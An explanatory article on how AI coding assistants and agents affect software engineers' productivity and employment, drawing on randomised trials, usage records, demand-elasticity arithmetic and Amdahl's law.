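# AI and software engineering jobs: the evidence on employment and the case for a controlled transition

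## Software work, coding assistants and how jobs are lost

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, building it, and keeping it running. Since 2021, tools built on large language models (AI systems that learn from text and code to produce more of it) have done a growing share of the building, and they now write much of the world's new code. Programmers adopted these tools unusually early and thoroughly, so economists look first at their jobs for signs of AI's effect on employment. That effect is hard to predict because a tool that does part of a person's work can lead employers to want either fewer such workers or more of them.

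### What software engineers do

US labour statistics separate computer programmers from software developers, though people often treat them as one occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as people who turn other people's designs into code, test it and fix errors. It counted about 121,200 of them in 2024. There were about 1.7 million software developers in 2025. According to the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need, design the system, plan how its parts will fit together and maintain it afterwards. They must know programming well, but writing code is "not their primary responsibility". Duties overlap in some businesses, but the distinction is useful because a programmer mainly writes code, while a software engineer also decides what to build and is responsible for the result.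 It also helps readers avoid misinterpreting the fall in US programmer jobs, which began long before coding agents and had already brought the total to about half its dot-com peak when Fortune (2025) reported on it.

Suppose a bank wants customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones. Writing the code for the button may take an afternoon. Before that, somebody has to find out what should happen to pending payments, which of the bank's older systems hold the card's status, and what the law requires if a freeze fails. Afterwards, somebody has to test the change without touching real accounts, release it, and fix it if it breaks, even at night.

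For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in the summer of 2024 how they had divided their last five working days among sixteen activities. Meetings and other communication took the most time (about 12 percent), followed by coding (11 percent), debugging, or finding and fixing faults (9 percent), designing systems (6 percent) and reviewing colleagues' code (5 percent). The other activities included security and compliance, customer support, tests, documentation and mentoring. The figures are rough, because only 8 percent of the people invited replied and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. The shares also look like medians, since the top five add up to just 43 percent and the eleven smaller ones could hardly make up the rest.

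Estimates of the share of working time that software engineers spend coding range from 9 to 61 percent, according to a 2019 paper quoted by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Part of the spread comes from what researchers count as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which the share passed 60 percent when it included debugging and reworking old code. Even at the top of the range, engineers spend more than a third of the week on other work.

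### From completing lines to completing tasks

The first mainstream coding assistants reached developers in 2021, according to Our World in Data. A programmer working in an editor typed the start of a line, or a comment describing what should come next, and the tool suggested a continuation to accept or ignore. Chat windows followed, where a programmer could paste in an error message and ask what was wrong. Both kinds of tool are coding assistants because a person directs the work step by step. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 44 percent of developers used AI tools in 2023 and 79 percent in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

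A coding agent takes on a whole task. Given a description of a fault or a wanted feature, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors, tries again, and hands back a finished change for someone to approve. Agents became everyday tools during 2025 and 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) builds on Li and colleagues (2025), who describe a move from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, in which 90 percent of respondents used agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the answers to correct for familiarity with its products.

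Most of these developers had not handed all their coding to agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, puts the average share of code written entirely by agents at about 47 percent, but only about 22 percent of developers relied on agents for more than 80 percent of their code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, found that experienced developers planned and supervised the agents' work and handled core business logic themselves. Agents have improved a good deal since that study, so its findings may already be out of date.

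### How a job disappears

A job is a bundle of tasks, such as writing a test or tracing a fault, for which an employer holds one person responsible. AI takes over some tasks more than others. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61 percent use it for debugging, but only 20 percent use it to release, run or troubleshoot live systems.

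Economists call a use of AI substituting when the tool does a task in the worker's place, and complementary when it makes the worker's own effort more valuable. The same tool can do both. An engineer who lets an agent write tests no longer does that task but has more time for design. These changes don't determine how many engineers the employer will want next year.

An employer that decides it needs fewer staff may lay people off, which is the visible way to cut jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs require severance pay, damage morale and lose the unwritten knowledge that lets staff use AI well. They argue that ordinary turnover would bring the same reduction within a few years anyway.

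Leaving a departed engineer's post empty avoids most of those costs, attracts no news coverage and could reduce employment quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for software developers and testers over the decade to 2035. Fewer than 19,000 of these come from growth. The remaining 87,000 or so, equal to between 4 and 5 percent of the workforce, replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers stopped filling those posts, the occupation would shrink by more than a fifth in five years without any dismissals.

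A job that a firm would have created but never advertises is even harder to detect, because no particular person has lost it. The loss hurts people looking for work, especially junior workers, who are at the start of their careers (studies define this group differently, for example as workers aged 22 to 25). Experienced workers may not notice it.

Jobs are also lost when customers stop needing a product. Chegg, which offered homework help, and Stack Overflow, which offered technical help, both laid off workers after AI gave their users another way to get that help. AI removed the need for those employees' jobs but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, did not do the work itself. Newer technology removed the need for telegraph operators in much the same way.

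Each of these is displacement, meaning the loss of work that people would otherwise have had. A count of layoffs alone would miss the jobs that employers left unfilled or never advertised.

### Why cheaper software can mean more engineers or fewer

If AI lets each engineer produce 30 percent more software, an employer with a fixed list of things to build needs fewer engineers. But software that costs less to make can sell for less, and customers then buy more of it, which creates more work for engineers. The net effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

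The simplest model makes labour the only cost and lets prices follow costs. Multiply each engineer's output by A, at unchanged pay, and the price of a unit of software falls to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity is a constant e, purchases grow by the factor A^e. Each engineer now makes A times as much, so the number of engineers needed changes by A^e divided by A, which is:

A^(e−1)

With A = 1.3 the price falls by 23 percent, and the outcomes are these:

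| Elasticity (e) | Change in software bought | Change in engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | 0% |
| 2 | +69% | +30% |

Optimists place software well above 1. Their argument is usually called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a version of it to code. They argue that AI does not replace engineers, so more demand for software means more demand for engineers. They point to US programmer employment, which grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions, and to modern cars, which contain about a hundred million lines of code. The blogger dr0l3 adds in *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* that compilers, open-source code and cloud computing each made software cheaper to produce, and that demand grew enough each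 time to absorb the gain. On this view, AI could put engineers out of work only if it removed every bottleneck in making software and demand for software had a ceiling.

The table shows that the condition about a ceiling is too strict. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 14 percent more software and employers still need 12 percent fewer engineers, even though demand has no ceiling. Jobs fall whenever demand grows more slowly than productivity. Past growth is weak evidence about whether demand will keep pace, because computers also became vastly cheaper over the same decades and opened up uses that had little to do with the cost of writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic, but they rely on this history, which is not enough to establish an elasticity.

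Automation has also reduced employment in some industries. Farm machinery raised output per worker, but people could eat only so much more, so farm employment collapsed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this case themselves. The handloom weavers, whom dr0l3 discusses as the hardest case for the optimists, are closer to software. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and demand for weavers boomed while weaving was still done by hand. The power loom then mechanised weaving too, and the number of handloom weavers fell from about 250,000 around 1800 to 7,000 sixty years later. dr0l3 replies that the power loom was useless to a weaver, whereas AI makes engineers better at their own work. That fairly describes an assistant, but an agent that could decide what to build and check the result would be more like the power loom.

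Forecasters have to judge AI's effect on employment separately for each occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects efficiency gains from AI to limit demand for procurement clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives, and projects that their employment will fall. But it projects growth in employment for software developers, because it expects much greater demand for software.

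The formula omits several factors, some of which can reverse the answer. It counts labour as the only cost of software. If half the cost is something AI does not make cheaper, the same 30 percent gain in engineers' productivity lowers the price by less than 12 percent. At an elasticity of 2, purchases then rise by 28 percent and employment falls by about 2 percent, instead of rising by 30 percent as in the simple version. Prices also may not fall when costs do. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, customers buy no more than before and employment falls by 23 percent whatever the elasticity.

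The model holds pay and customers' incomes constant, although people who lose their jobs have less to spend. It includes only one kind of engineer, so it can't represent juniors losing while seniors gain. It also leaves out timing, and an employer can stop hiring this month while new uses for cheap software may take years to appear. Most importantly, A multiplies what each engineer produces. If an agent could do the entire job, employers would meet the demand for cheaper software with more agents and would not rehire engineers, however strongly demand responded to price.

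### What has to be shown

Researchers often begin by scoring an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or how much people already use AI to do. Software work scores high on both measures. But a high score is compatible with every row of the table above and does not distinguish substituting from complementary uses of AI.

Measuring displacement requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. An occupation can grow and still experience displacement if it would otherwise have grown faster. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on work by Federal Reserve economists, describe US software engineering since the release of ChatGPT this way. An occupation can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or a correction after years of over-hiring. Estimates of displacement therefore depend heavily on how a study constructs its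 counterfactual.

A controlled transition means deliberately managing how fast, and on what terms, work passes from people to machines. Governments, employers and unions could all take part.

Two claims therefore need testing: that AI is displacing software engineers, and that someone should manage the change. Proof of displacement would not be enough to establish the second claim. The proposed management would also have to produce better results than letting individual firms set the pace.

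## Experiments on how fast programmers work with AI

How many engineers an employer needs depends partly on how much more each one can produce with AI. To measure this, researchers randomly assign which programmers may use AI, or on which tasks. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who avoid it, which would skew a comparison between them. If the randomly assigned groups are large enough, AI is the only likely cause of a clear difference between them.

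Randomised trials can show how AI changes speed on the tasks tested, but not how it changes employment, because a trial does not change how many people the employer wants, what customers pay or how much software they buy. In the formula A^(e−1), a trial helps to estimate A, the multiple by which each engineer's output rises, but not the elasticity e. Even the estimate of A needs adjusting, because the trials mostly cover coding. Coding and debugging took about a fifth of the week among the Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed. If AI cut that time by 56 percent, as in the most favourable trial, and changed nothing else, a week's work would take only 11 percent less time.

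Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes across studies of coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

### A new trial of two AI models

The most recent result comes from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

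Everyone did the same task, which makes the comparison clean, but this was a pilot with only one task, and its result is unusually easy to score. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the total gain from using it. It does suggest that estimates go out of date quickly, and the results that follow, which compare AI with no AI, all come from older models.

### The Copilot trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the first well-known trial in May and June 2022 and published it as *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They tested Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. They hired 95 freelancers, most of them from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and paid more to those who finished sooner. They randomly assigned 45 of the freelancers to use Copilot. In each group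 35 people finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

That is a 56 percent reduction in time, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 21 to 89 percent. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, although that pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, but the task is a bigger reason for caution. It was short and self-contained, with automatic tests that participants could see, and similar programs probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Google's trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller saving of about 21 percent.

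In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers' ordinary work rather than set exercises. They analysed trials, again of Copilot, that three companies ran in 2022 and 2023, when the tool mainly completed code as people typed. Their main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a change to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

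| Company | Developers in the trial | Rise in completed pull requests | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | 18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | 54% | 43 |
| All three combined | 4,867 after exclusions | 26% | 10 |

The combined gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. Another trial, at Accenture, failed when a layoff affected 42 percent of its participants, and including its remaining data lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

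These figures apply to developers who took up Copilot because their employer offered it. The average gain across everyone invited was smaller because many ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5 percent.

Less experienced developers gained more here too. According to MIT Sloan, output rose by 27 to 39 percent among junior developers and recent hires, and by 8 to 13 percent among senior developers. "Junior" refers to a person's grade at Microsoft and covers more than half of the sample, so it includes many people who were not recent graduates.

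Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because a developer can split the same work into more of them or write longer code that does nothing extra. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the changes, which is reassuring about quality, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

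Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, designed METR's first trial to avoid both artificial tasks and elastic measures of output. They recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

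Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, developers couldn't improve the measured results by splitting work into smaller pieces. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished work for the project's normal review, and reported their total time, including time spent on corrections that reviewers requested. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

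The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The raw gap was 34 percent, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent figure corrects for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

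In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. With only 16 developers, the study had too little data to separate the effects of these factors properly.

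The result is good evidence about experts working on familiar, demanding code with the tools of early 2025. It doesn't contradict the Copilot trials, because AI has much more room to help newcomers and people working on small new projects. The finding that programmers misjudge how AI affects their speed may apply more widely, though they don't always err in the same direction. Peng's freelancers estimated their gain at 35 percent when it was 56 percent. Participants in the two trials reported fairly similar benefits, although AI more than halved the time in one and lengthened it in the other.

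### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR began a second trial, with newer tools, in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for these ten (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the 47 newcomers (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more), but both intervals include zero.

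METR writes the first figure as a "speedup of -18%", which has confused some readers because the minus sign means that tasks took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster.

METR considers the new numbers a bad guide to the true effect, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half their tasks without it, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. Those who refused probably expected the largest gains, so the estimate without them understates how much AI helps.

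Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers who did join told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Leaving out such tasks also lowers the estimated speed-up. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers more likely to stay out of the study or withhold tasks.

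Some participants abandoned tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI was too low, which again understates the benefit of AI.

The remaining problems could distort the result in either direction. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, which made it hard to report how long the first had taken. Their reports would make AI look slower than it was if they counted all the elapsed time, or faster if they left out the minutes spent checking on the agent. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for instance in the number of tests they wrote, so the time saved understates the gain if the work was better and overstates it if the work was worse. Developers with agents also tended to choose tasks that suited AI, so a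 large time saving may overstate the value to the project.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. Suppose, for example, that developers withheld one task in five, and that AI would have cut the time on those tasks by 80 percent but saved only the measured 4 percent on the rest. If all tasks were equally long, the true saving would be 19 percent. Nobody has measured the withheld tasks, so this example can't correct the estimate, but it shows why the 4 percent figure can't safely be cited as evidence that AI barely helps.

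Microsoft had earlier faced a milder form of the same problem when developers in the comparison group of its Copilot trial kept asking for the tool, so it ended the trial ahead of schedule.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, held at an Indian IT services company in August 2026, in which participants had less chance to self-select. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Everyone was given the same 14 programming tasks over a single day. The company switched off their usual AI tools without warning, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could skip the trial because they had been assigned no AI. The results are a limited guide to everyday work because the researchers removed any task that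 the strongest model solved at its first attempt, and AI saves the most time on those tasks.

### What programmers believe they gain

Because trials without AI have become so hard to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. In the results, published that May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

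AI can speed up a task greatly and still add little value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days. If the chart was barely worth having, the researcher would never have made it without AI and has gained little from it.

Working three times as fast means taking 67 percent less time, far more than the 18 and 4 percent reductions in METR's second trial. Some of the difference could be real, since the survey came later and the trial had lost some of the keenest users of AI. But there are good reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output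 from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Thinking back to March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way, the survey's respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Developers in the trial had made a similar estimate. They believed AI saved them 20 percent of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them down. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so the trial doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong about 2025. Still, a company that sets staffing levels by asking employees how much faster they have become could cut too many of them.

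### Why larger gains for novices need not mean more jobs for them

Peng and colleagues hoped that larger gains for less experienced programmers would help people enter the profession. For example, suppose a junior completes four tasks a week and a senior completes eight. With the highest gains from the Microsoft trial, 39 percent for the junior and 13 percent for the senior, they would complete about 5.6 and 9. If pay didn't change, the junior would be better value relative to the senior than before, and an employer who could use either might hire more juniors.

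But juniors and seniors often do different work, and an employer may have a limited need for junior work. If each kind of work has its own demand, the formula A^(e−1) applies to each separately. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 39 percent productivity gain reduces the number of juniors needed by 15 percent, while a 13 percent gain reduces the number of seniors needed by 6 percent. At an elasticity of 2, employment would grow for both groups, and by a larger percentage for juniors. A larger productivity gain makes the change in employment larger, but whether employment rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand.

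The Copilot trials also compared juniors who had AI with juniors who did not, but employers no longer choose between those two. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms adopting Copilot usually buy licences for most of their technical staff. The alternative to hiring a junior may now be a senior who already has AI and hands the junior's tasks to an agent. The hiring decision therefore depends on how much a junior adds to what the AI can do without one. The Copilot trials could not measure this because a person worked on every task.

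Bennett and colleagues made that comparison possible by having the same AI models attempt every task with no human involved. They also gave AI to more than 2,500 employees from departments such as sales and marketing, who typically can't code. If these employees did nearly as well as junior developers, AI would have helped the least skilled most while making a new graduate's coding skills less valuable to an employer. The researchers predicted that, contrary to the Copilot pattern, AI would help people more if they had more coding knowledge and experience.

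Extra code from juniors also needs checking, often by someone more senior. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms without random assignment, found that coding agents slowed reviews and that a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding productivity gains did not fully carry over into more software or into changes in employment. Where review is the bottleneck, a junior who submits 39 percent more changes may mostly add to the number waiting for review.

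Employers also hire juniors for the engineers they will become, and heavy use of AI may slow that development. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a set of ready-made code) with or without AI. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant. Within the AI group, those who asked about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). The way they used AI may explain much of this gap, but participants chose how to use it, so the stronger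 learners may simply have asked better questions.

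## What records of real use show about programmers' tasks

Randomised trials measure how fast people finish tasks chosen in advance, but they can't show whether programmers who code faster publish more software. To find that out, researchers study records of ordinary work, such as saved code, published versions and logs of conversations with agents. These records cover far more people than most trials. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so the people who adopted agents may have been about to do more work anyway.

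### From lines of code to published software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that return a pull request.

The researchers used confidential Microsoft records to see when developers started using Copilot. They identified users of rival tools by searching public projects for signs such as the instruction file that Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads at the start of a session. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They did not use non-adopters from the same year because many people use AI without leaving a public sign of it. The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the matched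 developers. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the program, ready for use.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
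| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

With interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but published only 20 percent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the study as finding an eightfold rise in code and 30 percent more releases, but the 30 percent includes the effect of autocomplete. With autocomplete included, developers changed 17 times as much code.

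People often try a new tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool look productive. To measure this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan showed no lasting gain. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, settled at 23 percent more commits. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it is bias, most of the 109 percent gain from interactive agents remains.

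The averages give equal weight to someone who commits code once a fortnight and a full-time professional. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Companies mostly employ people who code a lot, so the 62 percent figure is probably the better guide to what an employer would see.

The estimate for releases is less reliable than the others because it covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. It also varied by product, from 29 percent for Claude Code to roughly zero for the interactive agents of Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, though different kinds of people may have chosen each product.

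All the adopters started by December 2025, and agents have improved since. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model that November. Demirer and colleagues also cite work by Suproteem Sarkar and Luke Melas-Kyriazi on the code editor Cursor. Its users sent its agent 44 percent more messages per week after new models arrived in late 2025, and the increase was concentrated in complex tasks. Demirer and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Sarkar, among others, for productivity gains of 35 to 40 percent from agents.

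Developers can publish more software without people using more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share that got fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

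Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could automate. Their argument is plausible and matters for the elasticity of demand, but the study can't support it because it has no data on software that companies build for their own use.

### How much agent-written code people keep

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The projects' developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records whether the person or the agent wrote each line.

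By September 2026, 59 percent of the code agents produced survived into the developers' commits, and developers deleted most of the rest. In the first release of the data, that April, the figure was 44 percent, the number Narayanan and Kapoor quote. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the dataset also more than tripled in size and came to include a wider mix of projects and agents.

The 59 percent figure is hard to judge because people throw away drafts of their own code too, and the study doesn't measure how often. The data also leave out sessions that developers abandoned entirely, which makes the agents look better than they were. The developers were early adopters working in public, and 16 percent of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

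In 41 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer committed. The share of such sessions rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote everything and 0.15 when they shared the writing with the agent. The rate for agent-written code was 3.8 times the rate for human-written code, down from the nine times that Narayanan and Kapoor cite from the April data. The scanner can raise false alarms, and people may give agents different kinds of work from what they write themselves, so agents may not cause the whole gap.

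The rate per line understates the extra work reviewers or other tools must do to find weaknesses, because agents also write more lines. At these rates, replacing 1,000 lines of human code with 8,000 lines written wholly by agents would raise the expected number of weaknesses from 0.12 to about 3.8, a thirtyfold increase.

Developers stayed involved even when the agents wrote all the code. Across the sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only 3 percent of its turns. Sessions in which the agent wrote all the code took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when the developer and agent shared the writing. These times exclude any reading and planning that people did outside the session.

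Few studies directly measure how engineers' hours have shifted, though METR's screen recordings and Chen and Stratton's finding of slower reviews both suggest that engineers do more checking. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, and respondents listed the effort of checking AI output among the main difficulties. Most of the respondents' teams did not objectively measure productivity or quality, so they could not say whether checking took up the time they had saved.

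### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a reason why so much more code produces so few extra releases. They divide software work into three layers. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering includes testing, checking, fitting the new code into existing systems and maintaining it. These layers are kinds of work rather than stages, and an engineer may switch among them many times a day. They argue that AI has compressed the executing layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

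In the earlier example of freezing a bank card, an agent could write the code in minutes, but people would still have to decide what the code should do and take responsibility if a stolen card kept working. Both tasks require someone who understands the bank's systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat that understanding as a separate bottleneck.

They expect the outer layers to remain even when AI becomes much more capable. Once every company can hand a decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. Software keeps getting more complex, so there are always harder decisions to make. On delivery, they say that today's AI is too unreliable for anyone to ship critical code unchecked, and that if it became reliable, society could still choose to hold people responsible through law and professional norms. The engineer would control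 AI much as a crane operator controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

The argument about decisions is weaker than it looks because it gives companies a reason to want some human judgement at the top but doesn't establish how many people that takes. If agents handle the routine choices, three engineers might make all the hard ones that ten used to make. Accountability rules don't fix the number of engineers either. A law can require a named engineer to approve each change, but an employer can then give that engineer five times as many changes to approve.

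### Checking the model with Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design helps to test the model. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

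1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 26 percent of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer can finish 1 / (0.74 + 0.0325), or about 1.29, times as much work in the same time. That 29 percent increase is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

The match is less impressive than it seems, because 26 percent is just one point in the range of published estimates, 9 to 61 percent, and the prediction changes a great deal across it:

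| Share of time spent coding | Extra output if coding is eight times as fast | Extra output if coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 19% | 20% | 23% |
| 26% | 29% | 35% |
| 61% | 114% | 156% |

The eightfold rise in code is also associated with 20 percent more releases, which would match a coding share of about 19 percent of the work. For all the tools combined, a coding share of 26 percent predicts a 32 percent gain, close to the observed 30 percent.

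Lines of code are also a poor measure of speed, since agents tend to write longer code than people. If the doubling in commits better reflects how much faster coding became, and coding takes up 26 percent of the week, the law predicts 16 percent more releases. Because programmers spend so much of the week on other things, almost any large speed-up in coding gives a similar prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is therefore possible, but the same numbers could also fit a rival explanation in which AI helps a little with everything.

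At a 26 percent share, the last column of the table supports one of their claims, that making execution instant and perfect would change little from here. Output would be 35 percent above its old level instead of 29 percent. The claim would be badly wrong if the share were 61 percent.

The model explains why the gain is not eightfold. A gain of about 30 percent could still lead to either fewer engineers or more, depending on how strongly demand for software responds to its price.

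### Agents at work in the outer layers

Demirer and colleagues' own estimates suggest that agents already do more than speed up the middle. They fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and in which extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

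(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the formula's two constants, a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with typing code. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applying the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, gives a gain of about 9 percent in releases, close to the measured 10 percent.

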